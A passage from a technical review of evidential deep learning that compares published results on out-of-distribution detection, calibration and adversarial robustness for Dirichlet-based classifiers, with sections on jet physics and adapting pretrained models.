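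The added term made more difference when the penalty on wrong-class evidence was strong. At a penalty weight of 1, which the original EDL reaches after ten passes, a CIFAR-100 network's accuracy fell to 34.3% without the term, compared with about 70% with it. The network without the term was still very well calibrated, with an average gap of only 1.6% between its confidence and its accuracy, because it gave low probabilities to almost everything and was usually wrong.

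The added term did little to identify errors. Pandey and colleagues ranked CIFAR-100 predictions by confidence and measured accuracy on the most confident ones. Accuracy on the top 20% was 99.4% with the term and 99.2% without it. On the top 50%, it was 96.4% with and 96.5% without.

Pandey and colleagues also tested OOD detection after few-shot training, in which a network learns from very few labelled images per class. They adapted a large pretrained vision transformer to CIFAR-100. Because this model starts with features learned from other images, its scores are not comparable with those of the CIFAR-10 networks in the shared test.

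### Comparing the gains with the spread

The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results from *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*. All columns except accuracy show AUPR in percent. The figures after ± are standard deviations over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Correct predictions | SVHN, top probability | SVHN, vacuity | CIFAR-100, top probability | CIFAR-100, vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
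| EDL | 83.6 ± 0.6 | 97.9 ± 0.2 | 78.9 ± 3.5 | 79.1 ± 3.7 | 84.3 ± 0.7 | 84.2 ± 0.7 |
| I-EDL | 89.2 ± 0.3 | 98.7 ± 0.1 | 83.3 ± 2.4 | 83.0 ± 2.2 | 85.4 ± 0.7 | 84.8 ± 0.6 |
| RED | 89.8 | 98.6 | 90.1 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 84.6 |
| R-EDL | 90.1 ± 0.3 | 99.0 ± 0.1 | 85.0 ± 1.2 | 85.0 ± 1.2 | 87.7 ± 0.3 | 87.7 ± 0.3 |
| DAEDL | 90.1 | 98.8 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 84.3 | 84.5 |
| F-EDL | 91.3 | 99.1 | 88.6 | 61.0 | 88.2 | 68.8 |
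| GEDL | 90.2 ± 0.5 | 97.2 ± 3.7 | 89.3 ± 3.3 | 92.6 ± 6.0 | 88.3 ± 2.5 | 85.4 ± 5.1 |

R-EDL improves OOD detection most reliably. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, it beats EDL by 3.4 points, several times the variation between runs. I-EDL beats EDL by about 1 point on the same test, little more than that variation.

Against SVHN, GEDL beats R-EDL by 4.3 points using the top probability and by 7.6 points using vacuity. Both gains are slightly larger than the standard deviation of GEDL's runs. Because each figure averages five runs, the gains are probably real, but their size is uncertain. Against CIFAR-100, GEDL is 0.6 points better than R-EDL with one score and 2.3 points worse with the other.

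In the experiment that removes parts of GEDL, the full method scored 93.6 against SVHN, compared with an average of 89.3 in the main table. Adding the individual parts improved the score by 1.4, 1.9 and 4.4 points. Because the full method's score has a standard deviation of 3.3 points between runs, these results don't reliably show which part helps most.

Vacuity again added little beyond the top probability. In EDL, I-EDL, RED, R-EDL and DAEDL, the two scores differ by about half a point at most. In F-EDL, vacuity is 19 to 28 points worse, but it may be the wrong score for that method, since F-EDL no longer uses an ordinary Dirichlet.

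The newer methods are not clearly better than an ensemble at detecting misclassifications. The best of them, F-EDL, has an accuracy of 91.3% and an AUPR of 99.1 for identifying correct predictions, the same figures that Charpentier and colleagues reported for an ensemble in 2020. F-EDL is better at detecting SVHN images as unfamiliar, scoring 88.6 compared with the ensemble's 80.1, though the two studies may have used different training splits.

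GEDL's AUPR for correct predictions, 97.2 ± 3.7, suggests that training sometimes goes wrong. Four runs at about 99 and one at about 90 would produce those figures. GEDL classifies about 90% of the images correctly, so an AUPR of 90 would mean that the network's confidence in that run was no better than chance at finding errors.

I-EDL ranked errors better than EDL did, but its probabilities were much less well calibrated. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.39 for I-EDL, 0.13 for EDL and between 0.04 and 0.05 for the other methods.

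### Smaller gains on near images

EDL's AUPR scores against CIFAR-100 (84.3) and SVHN (78.9) are not directly comparable, because the chance level is about 50 against CIFAR-100 but only about 28 against SVHN, which has the larger test set. The higher score against CIFAR-100 therefore does not show that the near images are easier to detect.

A rough correction is to divide each method's gain over chance by the gain that a perfect score of 100 would give. For EDL on SVHN, this is (78.9 − 27.8)/(100 − 27.8) = 71%. The table shows the results for the top probability.

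| Method | SVHN, far (%) | CIFAR-100, near (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EDL | 71 | 69 |
| I-EDL | 77 | 71 |
| RED | 86 | 70 |
| R-EDL | 79 | 75 |
| DAEDL | 80 | 69 |
| F-EDL | 84 | 76 |
| GEDL | 85 | 77 |

After this correction, every method does better on the far images. RED and DAEDL improve on EDL by 15 and 9 percentage points for house numbers, but by no more than 1 point for CIFAR-100. Their changes therefore helped with images that plainly differ from the training data, but hardly at all with unfamiliar animals and objects. R-EDL's gains are more even, at 8 points for house numbers and 6 for CIFAR-100 (closer to 7 before rounding).

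DAEDL's result is the more surprising of the two, since Yoon and Kim designed it to reflect distance from the training data. Feature collapse may explain the result, because a network trained only on CIFAR-10's ten classes may give a wolf much the same features as a dog.

### Softmax and ensembles on the same images

Tang and colleagues did include an ordinary softmax network and an ensemble of five. They used ResNet-18 instead of VGG16 and reported AUROC, so their figures can't be compared directly with the AUPR results above. Chance AUROC is 50 on both OOD sets. They also reported FPR95, which is usually the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones, so lower is better. Re-EDL is a later version of R-EDL.

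| Method | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | FPR95, SVHN | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 82.9 | 83.8 | 72.7 | 79.3 | 87.3 |
| Ensemble | 91.1 | 87.3 | 84.3 | 53.9 | 60.0 |
| NatPN | 86.5 | 86.2 | 85.0 | 71.7 | 65.7 |
| EDL | 82.0 | 80.4 | 82.6 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| I-EDL | 87.3 | 85.2 | 84.5 | 69.1 | 63.0 |
| Re-EDL | 90.1 | 90.9 | 87.4 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| F-EDL | 89.3 | 82.2 | 87.3 | 45.4 | 61.4 |
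| VI-EDL | 92.3 | 93.6 | 87.6 | 19.1 | 65.6 |

VI-EDL is clearly the best method for house numbers. For CIFAR-100, its AUROC is only 0.15 points higher than Re-EDL's, and the ensemble, I-EDL, Re-EDL and F-EDL all have better FPR95. As in the GEDL comparison, the gains were large on far images but not on near ones.

The ensemble beats EDL on both datasets, but Re-EDL and VI-EDL beat the ensemble by 3 to 6 AUROC points. Taken at face value, these results would be good evidence that a single evidential network can outperform an ensemble.

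However, the softmax baseline is weak. Tang and colleagues trained for at most 30 passes through the data, versus 200 in the GEDL experiments, and their softmax network classified only 82.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Pandey and colleagues reached 95% with evidential versions of the same network. Even Malinin and Gales's 2018 softmax network had an AUROC within half a point of VI-EDL's against CIFAR-100.

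The ensemble's members may also have been undertrained. The ensemble is 8 points more accurate than the single softmax network, whereas Malinin and Gales's ensemble gained only 1.4 points. Ensembling helps most when the individual networks make many different mistakes, so a gain this large suggests that the members were well below the accuracy they could have reached.

Tang and colleagues also tested VI-EDL after removing one or both of its main changes, the new penalty and the cosine layer. Without either, its accuracy was 66.9% and its AUROC against SVHN was 33.3. Adding only the penalty raised these to 73.9% and 82.5, and adding only the cosine layer raised them to 80.3% and 81.5. With both, they were 92.3% and 93.6. Accuracy rose along with detection every time, so some of the improvement in OOD detection may have come from a better-trained classifier.

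The two 2026 comparisons rank the older methods differently. Against SVHN, F-EDL's top probability beats R-EDL's by 3.6 points of AUPR in the GEDL table, while Tang and colleagues found F-EDL almost 9 points of AUROC behind Re-EDL. The networks, metrics and versions differ, so each result could be right for its own setting.

The reported standard deviations also differ widely. For EDL against SVHN, Tang and colleagues report 0.15 points over five runs, while the GEDL table lists 3.5. The different metrics and networks are unlikely to explain a factor of more than 20. If the larger figure is closer to the truth, VI-EDL's 2.7-point lead over Re-EDL on SVHN is much less certain than it appears.

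### Medical images

In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues trained networks on microscope images of blood cells and used images of colon tissue, kidney cells and abdominal organs as OOD data. The three AUROCs were between 15 and 43 for EDL, between 30 and 56 for the softmax network, and between 44 and 60 for the ensemble. Scores below 50 mean that the unfamiliar images tended to get more confident predictions than the blood cells did.

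VI-EDL scored between 72 and 77, and NatPN was next with 63 to 68. Tang and colleagues suggest that medical images can produce unusually long feature vectors, which an ordinary output layer turns into high evidence. The results fit that explanation, because VI-EDL's cosine does not depend on vector length and NatPN's density should be low for features far from the training data. But the direct support for long vectors is a comparison of three example images, one from CIFAR-10 and two from medical datasets.

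These images differ from blood cells at least as plainly as house numbers differ from photographs of animals. EDL's results therefore show that a method can fail badly on far OOD data too, and that its scores against SVHN are weak evidence of how it will handle other kinds of images.

### Corrupted photographs

Both teams also tested dataset shift. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* uses CIFAR-10 photographs with snow, changed brightness, pixelation or noise. As the corruption grew more severe, GEDL's uncertainty mass increased, and so did the mutual information and variance of its Dirichlet. The GEDL team thinks this agreement supports its view that the uncertainty mass measures uncertainty about the class probabilities.

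However, the three scores were almost certain to agree because they all come from the same Dirichlet. Mutual information is approximately (K − 1)/(2S) when S is large, the variance is proportional to 1/(S + 1), and the uncertainty mass is W/S, so all three rise when S falls. An ensemble's epistemic uncertainty followed a different curve, but the experiment doesn't show which curve better identifies the images that the network misclassifies.

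Tang and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images and tested whether each method could separate the noisy images from the clean ones. The table gives AUROC in percent for three noise strengths.

| Method | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.10 | Noise 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 51.2 | 53.7 | 55.9 |
| Ensemble | 57.9 | 71.3 | 82.5 |
| EDL | 53.2 | 61.2 | 68.8 |
| Re-EDL | 58.6 | 73.3 | 86.4 |
| F-EDL | 59.4 | 75.8 | 89.2 |
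| VI-EDL | 62.2 | 81.5 | 98.6 |

VI-EDL scored highest at every noise strength, though no method detected the weakest noise much better than chance. The test counts every noisy image as one that should be flagged, even if the network classifies it correctly. A classifier that copes well with noise has good reason to remain confident, so a low score isn't necessarily a fault. Measuring how well the uncertainty separates correct from wrong predictions on the noisy images would test whether it is useful under dataset shift.

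In a final test with driving scenes, Tang and colleagues added artificial rain or fog to 1,000 images. VI-EDL's average uncertainty rose from 0.41 to 0.58, while F-EDL's rose from 0.25 to 0.31 and Re-EDL's from 0.23 to 0.26. The paper gives VI-EDL's increase as 0.138, but the averages it reports differ by 0.168. Tang and colleagues propose that a car could alert its driver when the uncertainty passes a threshold. Average uncertainties don't show how many clear scenes would trigger a false alarm or how many rainy or foggy ones would go undetected.

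## Deliberately perturbed inputs, 2021 to 2026

Unlike rain or random noise, an attack is a small change chosen to mislead the network as much as possible. Kopetzki and colleagues tested four Dirichlet-based methods against such changes, using more than 138,800 attack settings. They posted the study in October 2020 and published it at the ICML conference in 2021. On CIFAR-10, small changes to the familiar photographs pushed OOD detection below chance for all four methods.

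The study did not test softmax networks, dropout or ensembles against the same attacks, so it shows that Dirichlet scores are fragile, but not that they are more fragile than the alternatives.

### Four methods and the size of the attacks

Three of the methods were PostNet, EDL and a Prior Network of the 2019 reverse-KL type, with CIFAR-100 images as its outliers for CIFAR-10. The fourth was a distilled ensemble, which trains five ordinary networks and then fits a single Dirichlet network to their outputs. Its loss for one image is

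L = −Σ_m ln Dir(π_m | α(x))

where π_m is the set of class probabilities from network m. If the five networks agree, the best fit is a sharp Dirichlet, and if they disagree, it is a wide one. All the CIFAR-10 networks used the VGG16 design, and the results are averages over five training runs.

The attack radius r is the largest total change allowed to an input, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to its values, which are scaled to between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a change of r = 0.5 spread evenly over them changes each by 0.009, or about 2.3 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. At r = 2, each changes by about 9 steps.

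Kopetzki and colleagues tested Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), the Fast Gradient Sign method and random noise. PGD was the strongest attack, and the results below are for PGD unless otherwise noted.

Charpentier's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty Estimation for Independent and Non-Independent Data* (2024), reprints the ICML study, which he co-wrote. Most of the figures below come from the thesis, but those for accuracy, MNIST, mutual information and radii above 2 come from the first version of the preprint. The two versions of the study agree on the undefended networks but use different certificates.

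### Confident mistakes

Kopetzki and colleagues first used label attacks, which aim to change the predicted class, and tested whether correct predictions still had lower uncertainty than wrong ones. The table gives the AUPR for correct predictions on CIFAR-10, with the network's accuracy in brackets.

| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 98.7 (89.5) | 88.6 (73.5) | 56.2 (51.7) | 7.8 (13.2) | 1.2 (2.2) |
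| Prior Network | 92.9 (88.2) | 77.7 (77.8) | 60.5 (68.4) | 37.6 (54.0) | 24.9 (37.9) |
| Distilled ensemble | 97.6 (86.1) | 91.8 (73.9) | 78.3 (59.1) | 18.1 (20.5) | 0.8 (1.5) |
| EDL | 97.9 (89.8) | 85.9 (71.7) | 57.2 (48.8) | 10.2 (11.5) | 4.0 (2.7) |

Much of PostNet's fall in AUPR, from 98.7 to 7.8, comes from the loss of accuracy rather than from a worse uncertainty score. The AUPR of a random score equals the accuracy here, so it would also have fallen, from 89.5 to 13.2.

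At r = 0.1, three of the methods still ranked predictions better than that moving chance level, but the Prior Network was already at chance. By r = 0.5, all four were below chance, meaning they tended to assign higher certainty to their mistakes than to their correct answers.

How far below chance an AUPR can go depends on the share of positives, p. In a fully reversed ranking, every negative case comes before every positive one. Precision then starts near 0 at the first positive and climbs to p at the last, and its average is

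floor = 1 + ((1 − p)/p) · ln(1 − p)

For PostNet at r = 0.5, p is 0.132 and the floor is 6.9, which is 0.9 points below the measured AUPR. For the Prior Network, the floor is 33.9 and the AUPR is 37.6. Both AUPRs are close to their floors, which means both rankings were almost fully reversed.

Charpentier considers the result notable because the attack does not target uncertainty. But the attack is designed to minimise the probability of the correct class, so it favours confident mistakes over doubtful ones. The few images that are still classified correctly have probably lost much of the evidence for their class, which would explain why their predictions look the least certain.

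The Prior Network kept the highest accuracy under attack. At r = 0.5 its accuracy was 54%, while the others reached at most 20.5%. Charpentier suggests that training on outliers may act as a kind of robust training.

The thesis gives differential entropy as the score behind these AUPRs, but they probably come from the Dirichlet strength S. The first preprint reports the same CIFAR-10 figures for S. At r = 0, where the type of attack can't matter, the preprint's table for the Fast Gradient Sign attack has slightly different figures for differential entropy (98.5 for PostNet, for example). The finding doesn't depend on which score was used, because mutual information fails in much the same way.

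The damage varied widely between datasets. On MNIST, all four networks still classified about 97% of the digits correctly at r = 0.5, and the AUPRs stayed between 96 and 100. On the Sensorless Drive data, a change of only 0.1 cut accuracy from about 99% to between 12% and 35%.

### Attacks that leave little trace

A drop in accuracy would do less harm if the uncertainty score flagged the altered images. To test whether it did, Kopetzki and colleagues mixed original CIFAR-10 images with an equal number of attacked ones and computed the AUPR for telling them apart using the score. An AUPR of 50 is chance level, and 30.7 is the lowest possible value.

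| Method | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 63.4 | 66.9 | 42.1 | 32.9 | 31.6 |
| Prior Network | 53.3 | 56.0 | 55.6 | 49.2 | 42.2 |
| Distilled ensemble | 55.8 | 60.5 | 57.3 | 38.7 | 32.3 |
| EDL | 48.4 | 46.9 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 44.5 |

PostNet and the distilled ensemble detected some attacks at r = 0.2, but at r = 2 they assigned higher certainty to nearly all the attacked images than to the originals. The team had expected larger changes to be easier to detect, because they take an image further from the training data. EDL's detection was slightly below chance at every attack size.

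A reversed score still contains information, so a detector could flag images with suspiciously high certainty. But that rule would also flag the most typical photographs of each class, and an attacker could avoid it by making a smaller change.

Kopetzki and colleagues concluded that no method could detect these attacks with any uncertainty measure, but their first preprint contains exceptions. PostNet's mutual information reached an AUPR of 76.3 on CIFAR-10 at r = 2, and the Prior Network reached 97.1 on MNIST at r = 0.5.

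That last score shows a problem with the test. At r = 0.5, the Prior Network still classified 97.4% of the attacked digits correctly, so nearly all its alarms were for correct predictions. Kopetzki and colleagues themselves argue that a network should ideally keep giving the correct class with low uncertainty under such changes, since a person usually can't see them. Such a network would score about 50 on attack detection. A score near 50 is a failure only if the predictions are wrong, as they mostly were on CIFAR-10, where EDL classified 11.5% of the attacked images correctly at r = 0.5.

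Weaker attacks were easier to detect. Under the Fast Gradient Sign method, EDL's detection AUPR on CIFAR-10 was between 58 and 66 for radii up to 2. Sensoy and colleagues used this attack in 2018, so their encouraging results on confidence under attack provide little evidence about stronger attacks. This study also did not train its Prior Network on attacked images, as Malinin and Gales did in 2019.

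### Attacks on the uncertainty score

The uncertainty attacks targeted differential entropy. Kopetzki and colleagues first altered only the CIFAR-10 photographs, to make them look unfamiliar, and then altered only the SVHN house numbers, to make them look familiar. The table gives the OOD detection AUPR for the first attack.

| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
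| PostNet | 81.8 | 64.3 | 47.2 | 22.4 | 17.6 | 16.9 |
| Prior Network | 54.4 | 40.1 | 30.0 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Distilled ensemble | 82.8 | 71.4 | 59.2 | 28.9 | 16.0 | 15.4 |
| EDL | 80.3 | 62.4 | 45.4 | 21.7 | 17.9 | 16.5 |

The lowest value, 15.4, is what the formula for a fully reversed ranking gives when p = 0.278, the proportion of CIFAR-10 photographs in the two full test sets combined. At r = 2, the Prior Network and the distilled ensemble were therefore more uncertain about practically every altered photograph than about any house number.

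The match also shows that familiar images are the positive class, although the study describes OOD images as labelled 1. If house numbers were the positive class, AUPR could not fall below 50.8.

Chance is 27.8, so PostNet still detects house numbers somewhat better than chance at r = 0.2, where it scores 47.2, but does worse than chance at r = 0.5, where it scores 22.4. PostNet achieves 75% of the possible gain over chance on unaltered images, 51% at r = 0.1 and 27% at r = 0.2. A change of 0.1, spread evenly over the image, shifts each value by about half a brightness step.

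Altering the house numbers instead lowered the scores similarly. PostNet fell to 23.3 at r = 0.5. EDL held up best against larger changes, scoring 34.6 at r = 0.5 and 28.0 at r = 1, though the second score is almost exactly chance level.

Two of the networks performed poorly even on clean images. The Prior Network's AUPR was 54.4, though Malinin and Gales's 2019 results with the same outliers and test images suggest it should have been far higher. On MNIST against KMNIST, EDL scored 69.0, far below the 97.0 later reported in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*. The study therefore doesn't show how these methods would respond to attack if they were well trained.

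OOD detection on digits was much harder to disrupt. When the attacker altered MNIST images by r = 0.5, the Prior Network's AUPR against KMNIST fell only from 99.6 to 97.8, the distilled ensemble's from 99.3 to 97.8, and PostNet's from 94.5 to 91.1. The abstract's general statement that OOD detection is not robust fits CIFAR-10 and the tabular data better than MNIST.

On Sensorless Drive, chance performance is about 44 if the classes are equally large. Without any attack, the Prior Network (32.3) and the distilled ensemble (31.7) scored below that, while PostNet scored 74.5. PostNet's score fell to 39.8 when the attacker altered the familiar data by only 0.1.

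When the attacker altered the unfamiliar Sensorless Drive data, PostNet's score fell from 74.5 to 32.1 at r = 0.5, then rose to 82.6 at r = 2 and 99.4 at r = 4. The rise means that the attack failed to find the most damaging change, not that PostNet had become robust. An attacker who may change an input by 4 may also change it by 0.5, so the true worst case can't improve as the limit grows. Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that PostNet's density estimate may explain the high scores, and inputs far from the training data should indeed receive little evidence.

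### The missing comparison

*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) describes standard OOD detectors in general as still vulnerable to adversarial changes, so there is little reason to assume a softmax score would have remained reliable under Kopetzki and colleagues' attacks.

The 2018 EDL and 2019 Prior Network experiments did include attacks on ordinary baselines, and the results favoured the Dirichlet-based methods. But neither set of experiments covered PostNet, a distilled ensemble or a direct attack on OOD detection.

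A fair comparison would attack each method through its own uncertainty score, which for an ordinary ensemble could be the mutual information between its members. It could not use differential entropy for every method, because differential entropy is undefined for a softmax output.

### Median smoothing and its guarantees

A failed attack does not prove that a network is safe, since a better attack might succeed. A certificate gives a mathematical limit on how much damage any input change within a given radius can do.

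For the ICML version, Kopetzki and colleagues adapted median smoothing, which *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Curry and colleagues, 2020) had developed for networks that locate objects in images. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of many copies of an input, computes the uncertainty score for every copy, and takes the median.

An attacker who moves the input by at most r can shift the cloud of noisy copies only so far. The new median must therefore lie between two percentiles of the original scores:

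lower percentile = Φ(−r/σ), upper percentile = Φ(r/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If r equals σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. Suppose the noisy copies of a photograph have a median differential entropy of −15, with −20 at the 16th percentile and −8 at the 84th. A change of size σ to the photograph then leaves the smoothed score between −20 and −8. In practice, the network scores a finite number of copies, so the limits hold only with high probability.

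To calculate a guaranteed minimum AUPR for OOD detection, the team gave every familiar image its highest possible uncertainty and every unfamiliar image its lowest. The table shows the measured AUPR under attacks on the CIFAR-10 photographs and the guaranteed minimum at r = 0.1.

| Method, smoothed | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | Guaranteed at r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
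| PostNet | 82.7 | 56.6 | 65.6 | 50.6 | 46.9 | 35.0 |
| Prior Network | 53.1 | 43.3 | 39.7 | 48.3 | 44.4 | 33.5 |
| Distilled ensemble | 75.8 | 46.2 | 50.3 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 35.6 |
| EDL | 87.1 | 58.6 | 61.2 | 60.6 | 62.4 | 34.1 |

At r = 0.5, smoothing took PostNet from below chance (an AUPR of 22.4, where chance is 27.8) to about chance (50.6, where chance is 50). The chance level was higher in the smoothed tests because they used equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, so the increase in AUPR overstates the improvement. EDL did a little better, staying about 7 to 12 points above chance at every radius from 0.1 to 2.

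Smoothing seems to have worsened performance under small attacks. At r = 0.1, the undefended PostNet kept 51% of the possible gain over chance, compared with 13% for the smoothed version. EDL fell from 48% to 17% with smoothing, and the smoothed Prior Network and distilled ensemble were below chance. The correction is rough, but the differences are large.

The guarantees are weaker still. With equal numbers of each kind of image, the lowest possible score is 30.7, and every method's guaranteed minimum was at or within about a point of that at r = 0.5 and above. Even at r = 0.1, the best guarantee for any version, including those with additional training, was 47.2, so no method was certified to detect OOD images better than chance. The calculation assumes the worst case for every image at once, so an actual attack might not be able to push the score that low.

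Smoothing did not make label attacks detectable either. With smoothing, the AUPR for separating attacked from original images was between 49.6 and 51.8 for every method and radius. The team counted this as an improvement wherever the score without smoothing had been lower. However, PostNet had modest success at r = 0.2 without smoothing, and smoothing lowered its AUPR there from 66.9 to 50.2.

Smoothing had mixed effects on identifying correct predictions. On unaltered images, it lowered PostNet's AUPR from 98.7 to 91.5 and the distilled ensemble's from 97.6 to 81.2. Under an attack of r = 0.5, it raised the Prior Network's AUPR from 37.6 to 59.9 but PostNet's only from 7.8 to 11.7. These scores depend on accuracy as well as on the ranking, so the gains don't necessarily mean that the uncertainty score improved.

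### Training on attacked images

Kopetzki and colleagues also combined smoothing with adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data with their original labels. They generated these images with either label attacks or uncertainty attacks.

At r = 0.1, PostNet's OOD detection AUPR was 56.6 with smoothing alone, 58.5 after training on label attacks and 55.9 after training on uncertainty attacks. The Prior Network's AUPR fell from 43.3 with smoothing alone to 36.7 after training on label attacks and 38.9 after training on uncertainty attacks. The added images all came from the trained classes, so adding them did not directly train PostNet, EDL or the distilled ensemble to keep uncertainty high on altered house numbers.

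In the ICML abstract, Kopetzki and colleagues wrote that median smoothing "significantly increases robustness". The figures support Charpentier's later assessment in his thesis, where he described the improvement from both defences as small and wrote that "adversarial robustness for uncertainty estimation is still unsolved".

The first preprint had used a different certificate, and its results show another obstacle, which is that each network was strongly biased towards one answer. The team chose an uncertainty threshold for each network and measured the share of images that the network certifiably placed on the correct side. With noise of σ = 0.1, PostNet's share was 99.3% for the house numbers but only 23.6% for the CIFAR-10 photographs. The Prior Network's share was 3.7% for the house numbers and 83.2% for the photographs.

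PostNet was certifiably wrong on another 74.9% of the photographs, meaning that the smoothed network classified them as unfamiliar and no change within the certified radius (0.17 on average) could alter that. A certificate guarantees only that an answer will stay the same, so a network that gives every input the same answer can have excellent certificates and be useless as a detector.

After training on label attacks, a network's results could reverse when σ changed. The Prior Network correctly certified 99.8% of the photographs and none of the house numbers at σ = 0.1, but none of the photographs and all of the house numbers at σ = 0.2. Training on images with random noise gave more balanced results for the other three methods. At σ = 0.1, PostNet correctly certified 63.3% of the photographs and 93.4% of the house numbers.

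### Certificates for other detectors and newer defences

Researchers working with ordinary classifiers had already obtained more useful guarantees, though for a narrower problem. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) reports provable OOD detection with almost no loss of accuracy on familiar images, even on CIFAR-10. Its method limits how confident the classifier can be on any input close to an unfamiliar image.

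*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* also gives an upper limit on confidence around each unfamiliar image, while keeping high accuracy and good detection of unaltered unfamiliar images. It deliberately leaves out attacks on familiar images. Such a guarantee would cover an attacker who disguises a house number as a familiar photograph, but not one who makes a familiar photograph look unfamiliar. Dirichlet-based methods failed against both attacks. These certificates limit the largest change to any single value, whereas Kopetzki and colleagues limited the total change, so the radii are not comparable.

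*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) proposed certificates that work with any network architecture. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, to clean the noisy copies before they reach the classifier. This addresses a likely reason for the losses in the 2021 experiments, where networks scored noisy images directly.

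*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) combines EDL with adversarial training for selective classification, in which the network may abstain. *AEGIS* (2026) uses evidential learning to detect adversarial inputs to vision sensors. It cites recent studies as evidence that EDL improves adversarial and OOD detection and gives more reliable uncertainty than ordinary confidence scores. As a general claim about EDL, this conflicts with EDL's results against PGD in the 2021 study.

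## Language models, particle physics and a class-count error, 2025 to 2026

Most tests of Dirichlet-based methods use small images, but three studies from 2025 and 2026 tested them on particle-physics data and language models. On the physics data, EDL detected errors better than an ensemble but was usually worse at detecting unfamiliar particles. On multiple-choice questions, evidential fine-tuning did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the highest published OOD scores for evidential language models came from code that counted five answer options for the unfamiliar questions and four for the familiar ones.

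### Jets from proton collisions

Proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce quarks, gluons and heavier particles, which turn into narrow sprays of other particles called jets. A jet classifier uses the momentum and direction of a jet's particles to identify what started it. In *Evidential deep learning for uncertainty quantification and out-of-distribution detection in jet identification*, Khot, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained evidential classifiers on three sets of simulated jets, with two, five and ten classes.

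They compared EDL with an ensemble of ten networks and with ten passes of Monte Carlo dropout, each of which took ten times as long to run. They also varied ζ, a number between 0 and 1 that scales EDL's penalty on misleading evidence. Sensoy and colleagues' original method corresponds to ζ = 1.

The unfamiliar inputs in the OOD tests were jet types left out of the five-class training data, whose classes are light quarks, gluons, top quarks, W bosons and Z bosons. The AUROC values in the table use vacuity as the uncertainty score for EDL. For the other two methods, they use the largest standard deviation of any class's probability across the ten predictions.

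| Test | EDL, ζ = 0 | EDL, ζ = 0.1 | EDL, ζ = 1 | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, two classes | 0.723 | 0.902 | 0.904 | 0.890 | 0.887 |
| Errors, five classes | 0.550 | 0.811 | 0.822 | 0.772 | 0.743 |
| Errors, ten classes | 0.602 | 0.842 | 0.847 | 0.782 | 0.745 |
| OOD: top quarks | 0.380 | 0.701 | 0.743 | 0.766 | 0.656 |
| OOD: W and Z bosons | 0.824 | 0.701 | 0.666 | 0.741 | 0.717 |
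| OOD: top quarks, W and Z bosons | 0.386 | 0.713 | 0.690 | 0.741 | 0.693 |

With the penalty applied, EDL detected errors better than both alternatives on all three datasets. A stronger penalty further improved error detection but lowered accuracy on the two larger problems. With ten classes, accuracy was 79.2% at ζ = 0.1 and 77.6% at ζ = 1, compared with 80.5% for the ensemble.

The ensemble was at a disadvantage because its score measures only how much the ten networks' predictions differ, so it misses jets for which all ten predictions are uncertain but similar. The ensemble's average top probability would flag those jets, but Khot and colleagues did not use it. They also did not include an ordinary softmax baseline.

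Their own results suggest that this matters. On the five-class data with ζ = 0, EDL's vacuity detected errors with an AUROC of only 0.550. A score based on the standard deviations of the Dirichlet, which also depend on the mean probabilities, reached 0.792 with the same network, higher than the ensemble's 0.772.

The ensemble beat EDL at detecting top quarks, even at EDL's best setting (0.756 at ζ = 0.6). It also scored higher when all three heavy particles were unfamiliar, but that score may be a misprint. The ensemble's accuracy and AUROC in that test are identical to those in the W and Z test, and its accuracy is lower than that of each individual network, which does not happen in the other two tests.

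EDL's best OOD result, 0.824 for W and Z bosons, came from the network with no penalty. The same setting scored well below chance on the other two tests. Khot and colleagues considered its vacuities, which were all close to zero, too noisy to rely on. Someone choosing ζ without examples of the unfamiliar particles could not know which setting to use.

Khot and colleagues trace EDL's difficulty to quark and gluon jets, which are very similar. EDL gave many of these jets high vacuity even though both classes were in the training data, so they were hard to distinguish from unfamiliar jets. When nearly identical jets have different labels, evidence for either class is often evidence for the wrong one, and the penalty in the loss pushes the evidence for both classes towards zero. A familiar but ambiguous jet therefore gets the nearly flat Dirichlet that is supposed to indicate ignorance.

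They also found that EDL's uncertainty on the two-class data stayed the same as they added training examples, although epistemic uncertainty should shrink.

### Converting pretrained models

Most people who use large models start from one that somebody else has already trained with cross-entropy. Chun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Transformation Network*, proposed a way to give such a model a Dirichlet output without retraining it. Their method, ETN, adds a small network that looks at the model's internal features and chooses a positive number A for each input. The Dirichlet parameters are

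α_k = softplus(A · z_k) + b

where b is a learned constant, the same for every class. Multiplying all the z values by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so the model keeps its original predictions. ETN learns a distribution for A and averages the results over 20 samples from it, which requires only one pass through the large model.

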